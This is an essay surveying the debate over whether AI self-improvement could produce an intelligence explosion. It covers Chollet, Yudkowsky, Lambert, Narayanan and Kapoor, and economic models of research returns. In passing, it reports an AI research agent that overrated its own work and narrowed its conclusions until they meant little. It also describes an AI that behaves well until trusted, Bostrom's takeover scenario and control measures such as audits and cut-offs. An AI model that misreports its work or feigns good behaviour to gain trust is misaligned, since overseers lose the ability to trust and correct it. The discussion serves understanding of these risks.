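Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats chance when we average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that we do not face all possible problems, and that in a world with patterns one learner can be more general than another. His example was a rule that Laplace made famous for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) of being heads, which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule uses no prior information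 about the coin, yet it soon does well on any biased coin and loses very little on a fair one. A person is more general still, and would also notice a coin that alternated between heads and tails.

He granted that any mind needs some experience of its environment, but thought it might not need much. An AI that took three days to learn to use an octopus's body would hardly be held back. He also thought we could learn little about the limits of intelligence from human geniuses, because all human brains are about the same size and speed and share one design. He found it unbelievable that brains were not a bottleneck to progress. If AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but their computers did not speed up, he guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast instead of 1,000, which would still be a large increase.

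Language models have since made part of this dispute out of date. Chollet compared an isolated superhuman mind to a clever child raised in the jungle, but today's systems learn from most of what people have written down. That supports his view that knowledge from outside the brain matters enormously, but it also means that AI already has much of that knowledge. The written record doesn't include the results of experiments that nobody has run, so an automated researcher still has to run them, in the physical world or at least on a large number of chips.

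Chollet's historical argument is harder to dismiss. He holds that science, the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, has progressed at a roughly linear rate. Physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before, as did mathematics and medicine, although far more people were working on them. In the AI Podcast interview clip *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but says that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. MIRI replies that the world economy has kept growing exponentially because people found ways around their bottlenecks. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science but blamed bureaucracy, which seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

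### Limits that are still a long way off

Thorstad makes the bottleneck argument precise. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the last tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Some of what AI depends on is obviously slow, including mining, power stations and chip factories. Physics also limits hardware, because the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes them overheat. Algorithms might also stop improving if the best ones are already close to the best possible.

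*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues more broadly from precedent. The Earth still exists in roughly its present form, so over billions of years something has always stopped processes that feed on themselves before they got completely out of control. The essay allows that AI could be the first exception.

These are strong reasons to think that growth will end, and almost nobody disputes that it will. Chalmers wrote that physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence, but thought it unlikely that human brains were anywhere near the limit. Yudkowsky called the inference from limits to safety "bounded, therefore harmless". He noted in the MIRI reply that a supernova is not infinitely hot, but a fireproof suit is still no use against one. Precedent also suggests that growth can do harm before it ends. Early photosynthetic bacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which was poisonous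 to much of the life around them, before other processes restored a balance.

Thorstad's arithmetic also allows a tenfold speed-up, which would put ten years of progress into one. That is an intelligence explosion as most people now use the term. To rule it out, the part of AI research that cannot speed up has to be considerably larger than a tenth. If that part is half of the research, automation can at most double the pace.

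### Lambert on the losses in real model building

Nathan Lambert, who has trained open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, believes that the stubborn part is large. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he agrees that AI is becoming central to AI development and expects large, destabilising changes within a few years. But he thinks progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential in hindsight. A runaway requires a loop that is closed, amplifies itself and loses no efficiency as it runs, and Lambert expects friction to undermine all three conditions.

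Much of the friction comes from how narrow the automatable work is. AI agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on a test set, but a model with a lower error is not always more useful to its users. Lambert says that more than 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, which is a different skill from optimising one of them. Lambert remembers similar excitement about "AutoML", software that searched for better network designs, when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but AutoML never changed his job.

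Lambert also doubts that large numbers of agents can work usefully on one problem. A researcher with three or four agents gets far more done than one with none, and some people can keep thirty or forty busy. But hardly anyone could think of three or four hundred worthwhile tasks a day, and Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Finally, while small optimisations cost less than a million dollars a day, he does not believe that companies will let AI systems experiment unsupervised with billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

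Lambert's judgement comes from having done the work, and it explains why impressive benchmark results may not speed up a laboratory very much. But it applies to models at one moment. Managing many goals at once is a skill, and Lambert gives no strong reason why AI could not learn it, as it learned to program. His point about copies is harder to answer, since better models could still all think alike.

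The same disagreement came up over *Rebooting the singularity*, a 2025 reply to Thorstad and other critics by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson. They assume in their model that doubling the effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers, each worth as much as a separate person. A reader objected that identical copies bring no new ideas or training, and that a company staffed entirely by copies of one person would share all her blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of a talented engineer, whom he called Ava, could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to settle for ever weaker candidates. The reader agreed that the first few copies would be useful, but thought that science depends on people who disagree.

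Both are guessing, because nobody has run a laboratory of automated researchers like Ava. Arguing against Chollet, Yudkowsky cites a 1999 chess game in which the champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. He used the game to show that one very good mind can beat a crowd, but it also suggests that twenty million automated researchers might achieve much less than their number implies.

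### What is left when growth has to stop somewhere

Some philosophers have responded to the critics by defending a weaker version of the hypothesis. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change the abilities of AI models enough to matter for safety. *Rebooting the singularity* separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying and much easier to defend, though they don't give up on the strong one.

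This retreat weakens the defenders' case for catastrophe. Bostrom's scenario, in which one system leaves all rivals behind and gains control of the world, requires a great deal of growth, and a burst worth a few years of ordinary progress might not be enough. Thorstad makes this point. Anyone who drops the singularity hypothesis but still predicts catastrophe has to explain how less powerful systems could cause one.

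But it also weakens many of the objections. The limits set by atoms, power stations and the end of Moore's law matter little to a software intelligence explosion, which takes the existing chips as given and needs only a few more doublings of efficiency. It does matter whether the best algorithms are close to perfect, but the training needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years, which suggests that researchers have not run out of ideas. Chiang's objection is much weaker once the loop runs on known engineering methods.

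Chollet's bottlenecks and Lambert's friction become more serious when the supply of chips is fixed. If the number of researchers multiplies while the computing power for experiments stays the same, each researcher gets a smaller share of it. A loop that runs on software alone also depends entirely on ideas, so it matters more how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

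## The case that society, not capability, sets the pace

Even if the loop ran away and AI companies found better algorithms every week, hospitals, law firms and factories would still have to work out what to do with them. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that to take decades. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that it will change society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, or that it is predictable, as they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

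Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the loop will run away, but their main argument is against premise 5, that gains in AI research quickly turn into power in the world. They wrote that this argument would hold even if AI methods could improve arbitrarily fast, because AI's benefits and dangers come mainly from using it rather than developing it.

### Four stages, each with its own delays

They divide the path from laboratory research to economic change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns a method into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which workplaces, professions and laws adapt to it. Narayanan gives an example from programming in his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models are the invention, and a code editor with built-in AI is the product. Early adopters use it to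 make simple apps for themselves, and during diffusion people get used to software tailored to each of them.

Even invention may be slower than the growth in research suggests. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but researchers concentrate on popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas struggle more to gain attention in fields that publish more papers.

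Products take longer to develop because they have to be reliable. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which supplied data for better software. But this took over two decades, because nobody could let the cars learn from millions of crashes. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies are unlikely to let AI companies scale up quickly.

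Adoption looked fast even in 2024, when 40% of American adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had taken three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a chatbot costs far less than a computer did, and that hours of use matter more than the number of users. Their reply was reasonable at the time, but the growth in Anthropic's revenue since then suggests that some customers now use AI heavily.

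### How factories took up electricity

Their main historical example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's work, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Factory electrification took roughly forty years to reach the halfway mark.

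In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Creative Strategies' *AI Is Our Electricity Moment* describes how many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor, kept everything else and gained little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in whatever order suited the work, but that required new floor plans, new ways of supervising people, and different hiring and training. Factories had to discover all this by experiment. David linked the spread of small motors to a rise of five percentage points in productivity growth between 1919 and 1929.

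Steam had followed a similar course. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, about six decades after James Watt patented his improved engine.

These cases make a long delay a reasonable first guess for AI, but the causes of the earlier delays may apply less to AI. Part of the delay came from having to rebuild factories that still worked. That applies to AI in robotics and manufacturing, but much less to AI that does office work on computers people already own. The rest came from not knowing how to use the new technology, and a sufficiently capable AI, unlike an electric motor, could help plan its own introduction.

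### Why intelligence is not the same as power

Bostrom's scenario moves from superior intelligence to control of the world. Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" obscures the important step, and prefer to discuss power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Like Chollet, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this greater power to knowledge and tools, and they count AI as one more tool. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people who use AI.

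They admit that chess is an exception, because a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever move it recommends. They attribute this to speed, and think that few important tasks depend on speed in the same way. They also make two testable predictions, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If many important tasks turn out to resemble chess, people working with AI will add little to what it does alone, and the distinction between the two will offer little reassurance.

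Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. The fear is that greater capability will give AI systems power, and that people will then lose control of them. Believers in superintelligence mostly treat that gain in power as unavoidable, so they try to ensure that a powerful AI will have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI systems from gaining the power. They suggest giving each system only the access its task requires, auditing it, and installing automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a market crashes. They expect supervising AI to become a growing part of most people's work.

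Narayanan and Kapoor also think organisations will give AI important decisions only after it has done well in smaller ones. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owners will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. This gradual process would catch an AI that misunderstands its instructions, but not one that behaves well until it gains trust. They regard the latter danger as an engineering problem that AI can help to solve.

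### Tasks that nobody can mark automatically

The same authors think that tests of AI exaggerate how close it is to doing people's jobs. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but exams mostly reward knowledge, and much of a lawyer's work involves judgements with no single right answer. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, which Narayanan co-wrote, acknowledges that benchmarks can also understate what AI can do, for instance by giving it too little time or too small a budget. It recommends long, messy, realistic tasks that people assess in detail.

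Kapoor's team applied this to AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) introduces "shadow evaluations", in which an AI system works on the central question of a good unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result. They can judge it far better than an overworked reviewer who has never studied the question. The two tasks were to find a precise way of controlling a chatbot's personality and to build a fault detector for a type of neural network. The system, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 worth of computing for each.

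The AI system did all the engineering without help. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese edition of a report by *Nature*, it ran hundreds of experiments, reviewed the literature competently and caught its own fabrications. But the original authors gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The system settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when its method failed. It reviewed its own work too generously, narrowed its conclusions until they meant very little, and left much of its time and computing power unused. A second model with different supporting software failed in similar ways.

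Two papers are a small sample, and some researchers told *Nature* that better supporting software would fix part of the problem. But a separate test by Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the gain from the human method.

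How much this matters for an explosion depends on how much of AI research is open-ended. Clark thinks most of it is patient engineering, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did well. If he is right, AI could greatly speed up research while still failing at open-ended work. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the evaluations as models improve. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that even if AI overcomes these weaknesses, a shortage of computing power or the need for real-world data could slow progress.

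### What changed between 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor gave self-improvement only a few sentences. They allowed that it might speed up AI methods without limit, but thought it more likely that AI's share of the research would grow gradually, since developers already relied heavily on AI. By November 2026 they had founded a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. Its first research question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They say they take self-improvement seriously and want early warning of its effects, although they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

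Narayanan had conceded more in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he argued that the "normal technology" framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. This is narrower than the 2025 claim, which was supposed to hold however fast AI methods improved. He still maintained that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

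In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and his colleagues place themselves between two groups. The first expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. It includes many heads of AI companies and some of their fiercest critics, and those critics therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. The second group wants to fit AI into existing professions and rules. When the first group predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and his colleagues agree about the trials, but want to ask how testing could become faster, for instance by simulating some of it on computers.

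The medical example also shows a limit of the argument. Suppose that finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. An AI that found drugs instantly would shorten the wait for each one only from twelve years to eight. But if it found a thousand at once, and there were enough doctors and patients to test them in parallel, all the successful ones would arrive together after eight years. A slow step delays the change, but it reduces its eventual size only if the step can handle just a few cases at a time.

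### Resilience or keeping AI in few hands

People who expect an intelligence explosion have good reason to want only a few organisations to possess powerful AI, because governments can monitor a small number. Policies to restrict access include export controls, licences for building advanced models, and bans on models that anyone can download. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls these policies nonproliferation and argues that they will fail. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep reducing the cost, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. Concentrating AI in a few models also means that a flaw in one affects everyone who relies on it, just as worms once spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows.

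Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, they would improve email filters, browser protections and staff training, since a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. They would also strengthen the free press, require companies to report more about their AI, protect whistleblowers and build expertise in government. They argue that these measures are worth having whether or not an intelligence explosion comes, so governments don't need to settle that question first. They distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe because there are no comparable past events or precise models to base them on.

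Some of their other proposals do depend on who is right. They would encourage competition and freely available models, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course. That is sensible if warning comes early enough, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### What slow diffusion would not slow down

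The companies at the centre of the intelligence-explosion argument can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, November 2026) reported figures from OpenAI showing that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Some of its researchers used up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents. OpenAI says people are still central to the work, and the agents failed three-quarters of one set of difficult programming tasks. Even so, the people who adopted these tools also built them, and their company has strong reasons to reorganise around them.

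AI workers might not need existing organisations either. In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), the blogger theahura sees no reason why AI can't do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. If so, a new firm staffed by AI could compete with established firms without waiting for them to change their habits. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reject the idea of a "truly post-human bureaucracy" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). An AI-run firm would still need customers, suppliers and permits, so society could slow it down, but probably less than it slows an established company that has to retrain its staff.

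Harm can also spread faster than benefits. A hospital needs its doctors' cooperation to use AI well, but an attacker can use AI against the hospital's computers without anyone's cooperation. Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that people find destructive uses of a new technology before constructive ones because destroying is easier than building, and that institutions take time to catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they explain that their argument about jobs rests on slow diffusion, while their answer to misuse is resilience. They warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience may have to take harsher and less effective measures later. Their case for safety therefore depends on governments acting in time, and the history of electricity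 is no guarantee that they will.

### Common ground with the authors of *AI 2027*

Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the text of *AI 2027*, answered the 2025 essay with one called "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". That September, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they found it hard to see a middle ground between the two views. But two months later, they published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had co-written *AI 2027*.

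The five agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that it will behave like a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. They also agreed that strong AGI might not arrive this decade, but that it would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use in the near future. They expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon, but thought it might still fail at everyday tasks.

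They also agreed on a good deal of policy. They thought people should not let AI control critical systems, because nobody yet knows how to make sure it has the aims its developers intend. They wanted companies to be open about what they are building, and governments to have enough expertise to follow it. All five thought that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

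The two sides still disagree about whether companies could build strong AGI largely inside their own laboratories. *AI 2027* argues that automated research could produce it within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many of the necessary abilities can come only from long use in the world, as happened with self-driving cars.

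## Whether better AI outruns the growing difficulty of research

If AI companies can do most of the necessary work inside their own laboratories, as *AI 2027* predicts, whether an intelligence explosion happens depends heavily on premise 3, that the gains from better AI outrun the growing difficulty of research. Economists have a standard model for comparing the two, and most of the numbers in this debate come from it.

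### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Applied to AI, it reads:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises, *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The argument is about the two exponents.

*λ* (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If it were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the pace of progress. Researchers repeat one another's work and spend time coordinating, so *λ* is usually below 1. With *λ* = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only about 52%.

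*β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it were zero, a team of fixed size could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If it is above zero, the team's growth rate falls as efficiency rises. With *β* = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency lowers that rate by about 24%. As Ord explains, Jones thought that technology had kept growing exponentially because it supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

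Automation gives research a different source of labour. Suppose that AI does all the research, that each automated researcher is as good as a human one, and that the amount of computing power, *C*, stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Ord notes that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made the same move in 1985, in a model where AI labour speeds up Moore's law. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives:

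d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Only the last factor changes as software improves. If *λ* is larger than *β*, each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if *λ* is smaller, each gain lowers the growth rate. The ratio *λ*/*β* is *r*, the returns to research effort, so the growth rate rises as software improves when *r* is greater than 1.

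If *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, then *r* = 1.5. When efficiency doubles, the extra researchers raise the pace by 52%, and the harder ideas then cut it by 24%. Each doubling therefore takes about 13% less time than the last. If the first takes six months, ten doublings take just under three years, compared with five years at a constant pace. By then software is about a thousand times as efficient and is improving four times as fast as at the start.

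With *λ* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.5, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. If the first doubling again takes six months, ten doublings take about seven years, and the pace has halved by the end. Software is then about a thousand times as efficient. The starting pace could also be much faster than today's, since a company would have millions of new researchers on the first day. An *r* below 1 rules out a loop that keeps speeding up, but it allows a large burst of progress that gradually fades.

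The ratio doesn't determine how sharply progress speeds up, either. If *λ* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.2, *r* is still 1.5, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last. If *λ* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.6, *r* is also 1.5, but each doubling takes 19% less time. Chan and colleagues estimate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, which implies a gap between *λ* and *β* of about 0.4, twice the gap in the 13% example.

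The notation is a trap for anyone comparing papers. Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + *λ* − *β*, so his *r* would be 1.2 where Chan's is 1.5, and 0.9 where Chan's is 0.8. The threshold is 1 on both definitions, but the numbers are otherwise not interchangeable. (An exponent above 1 is also what sends such an equation to infinity on a definite date.)

Ord treats this "labour explosion" as something of a lower bound, since automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more productive. But the model also assumes that research needs only labour. If AI labour can't replace some other input, such as chips for experiments, the actual feedback loop is weaker than in the model.

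### Estimating *r* from past progress

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, *r* is that growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. For Moore's law, research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, so *r* for chips was about 5.

That is surprisingly high for the standard example of research getting harder. The main source on the subject is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists studied fields from agriculture to semiconductors. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they found that steady growth in these fields requires ever more research effort. In Jones's equation, this means that *β* is above zero, but a sceptic about the intelligence explosion needs *β* to be larger than *λ*. Chip research had an *r* well above 1 and still did not produce runaway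 growth, because doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double the number of people who design chips.

Software behaves in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. The estimates in both imply that a fixed research staff would not produce accelerating progress in software. There is therefore strong evidence that *β* is above zero for AI too, but how large it is compared with *λ* remains an open question.

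Eth and Davidson tried to answer this by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of human researchers. Efficiency was harder to estimate. Forethought gives doubling times of 15 or 16 months for image recognition and four months for programs that play Go. Eth and Davidson gave the most weight to language models. One analysis found that the training efficiency of these models had doubled about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14, excluding improvements made after pretraining. Another found that the cost of running a model of given quality halved about every 3.6 months, but this figure included cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson used six months, about midway between the two.

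That was probably faster than research effort had grown, which would put *r* above 1. Their method may understate *r* because measuring efficiency misses some real progress, such as the work that turned a raw language model into ChatGPT. It may also overstate *r* because it counts only people and leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which was also growing very fast. If that computing power counts as research effort, the same progress took more effort and *r* is lower.

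They also looked at algorithms outside AI for evidence of what might happen if AI research moved to quite different methods. For problems with very large amounts of data, close to half of the families of algorithms had hardly improved in several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year. Past averages could therefore be a poor guide to future progress if today's methods stop producing improvements.

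Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9. If *λ* is 0.6, each doubling would take between 7% and 18% less time than the last. Chan and colleagues describe the data as limited and the models as stylised. The estimates can support only tentative conclusions, and Ho and Whitfill titled their 2025 article *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*.

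Estimates of *r* are so uncertain because reasonable assumptions can put it on either side of 1. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 2.5-fold, for pretraining at the largest scale, to tenfold, for all methods together. The staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the slowest efficiency growth by that of the fastest staff growth gives an *r* of about 0.8, while using the fastest efficiency growth and the slowest staff growth gives 3.3.

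These estimates also credit better algorithms with any improvement that growth in computing power doesn't explain. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining methods had improved by only 1.5 times a year for small training runs, against 2.5 times for the largest. Some of the measured progress may therefore have appeared only because companies kept making their training runs bigger, and a loop running on a fixed supply of chips would not get that part. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for methods suited to large runs because the runs were growing. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have strong reason to look for other methods, though nobody knows whether they would find equally good ones.

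### The 15% threshold

The estimates of *r* concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether the loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration now, while people still do much of the work. They multiply *r* by the rise in research effort that comes from more capable AI and by the rise in capability that comes from more efficient algorithms, and the product has to exceed 1.

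Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1, because efficiency, the number of researchers and the supply of chips had all been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which models trained with twice as much computing power score about 4.5 points higher. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount.

They have almost no direct evidence of how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable, so they calculate how much it would have to increase, which is about 15% for each point on the index. Over 4.5 points, that compounds to roughly a doubling. Research effort must therefore roughly double each time software becomes twice as efficient, or the next doubling in efficiency will take longer. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have met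 the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The estimate of the actual figure starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude let them get about four times as much done. A fourfold increase over 16 points is growth of about 9% per point.

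This 9% is probably too high. The fourfold uplift comes from a survey in which staff estimated their own gains, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. METR's own survey of technical workers found an uplift of about twofold, and METR (2026) notes that both surveys were published with strong cautions. Making staff more productive also speeds up research by less than the same factor, because research needs more than labour. Yet even 9% is below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet self-accelerating over this period.

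The threshold is no more certain than the 9%, though, because it depends on *r*, which depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. If research effort triples each year and the rest of the calculation stays the same, the published estimates of efficiency growth give quite different thresholds.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | *r* | Extra research productivity needed per point |
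|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If the highest estimate were right, the reported 9% would already be enough. But research effort has probably grown much faster than threefold recently, which lowers *r* again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

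An average for the whole period also can't show whether the loop had passed the threshold by the end of it, because the gain per point may have changed along the way. Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point to be worth more than the last, noting that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain per point had started at zero in early 2025 and risen evenly, it would have had to reach about 17%, above the threshold, to average 9%. This is only an illustration, and it takes the fourfold uplift at face value.

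In a 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's authors, called their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They listed several things that could make an acceleration fade, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They said they could not rule out a rapid, extended acceleration.

### Why Ramez Naam finds a much weaker loop

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam used the same model and reached a more sceptical conclusion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he wrote that on the best current data the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". By comparison, getting from 9% to 15% requires a loop less than twice as strong.

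Most of the difference can come from the treatment of the fourfold uplift. Cunningham and colleagues use it as a ceiling, to show that even a very favourable number falls short, but someone looking for a best guess would reduce it. Salaries have made up around a third of the cost of developing models, according to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises the total by only about 59%. Over 16 points, that is 3% a point, about a fifth of the threshold. If the true uplift is two instead of four, the figure falls to about 1.5% a point, or a tenth of the threshold. Naam may not have made exactly these adjustments, but they are reasonable and produce his range from the other paper's data.

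Naam also relies on figures from OpenAI. Researchers there came to use 124 times as many tokens each, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. He takes this as a sign that huge increases in AI activity produce small increases in useful work. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because tokens are cheap enough to use on tasks of little value, so a large rise in their use doesn't show how much the most valuable uses achieve. The number of experiments also depends on the supply of chips, and it doesn't show whether AI helped people choose better experiments. Still, 1.6 is well below four, and it is closer to a measure of research than people's impressions of their own productivity are.

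He adds that Anthropic has described more powerful AI as key to *maintaining* the current pace of progress. This fits a loop below the threshold, in which AI adds a good deal to research but the growing difficulty of research offsets the gain.

Naam's number is a defensible estimate of how strong the loop has been, but he also applies it to the future. He is right that diminishing returns would not disappear even if fully autonomous AI did all the research. But the data come from a period when AI did only part of the research, and the loop should get stronger as AI's share grows.

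Cunningham and colleagues also calculate the gain per point by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI by the value of a one-point improvement, measured in extra copies of the model. On older estimates, a model that scores one point higher is worth 15 to 30% more copies. If running AI made up a tenth of research spending, the gain per point would be 1.5 to 3%, much like the adjusted figures above. At half of spending, it would be 7.5 to 15%, and the top of that range just reaches the threshold. The share could not reach 100%, because experiments need chips too. But if the loop is now a fifth or a tenth as strong as it needs to be, automation alone could close most of the gap.

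Chan and colleagues conclude from the same calibration that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Naam agrees that AI research was below the threshold but differs with them on how much that reveals about the next few years. He calls his estimate tentative, expects AI to keep improving extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Both readings came before METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before.

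Knowing what share of research spending goes to running AI would do the most to narrow the disagreement, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it.

### What another million researchers would add

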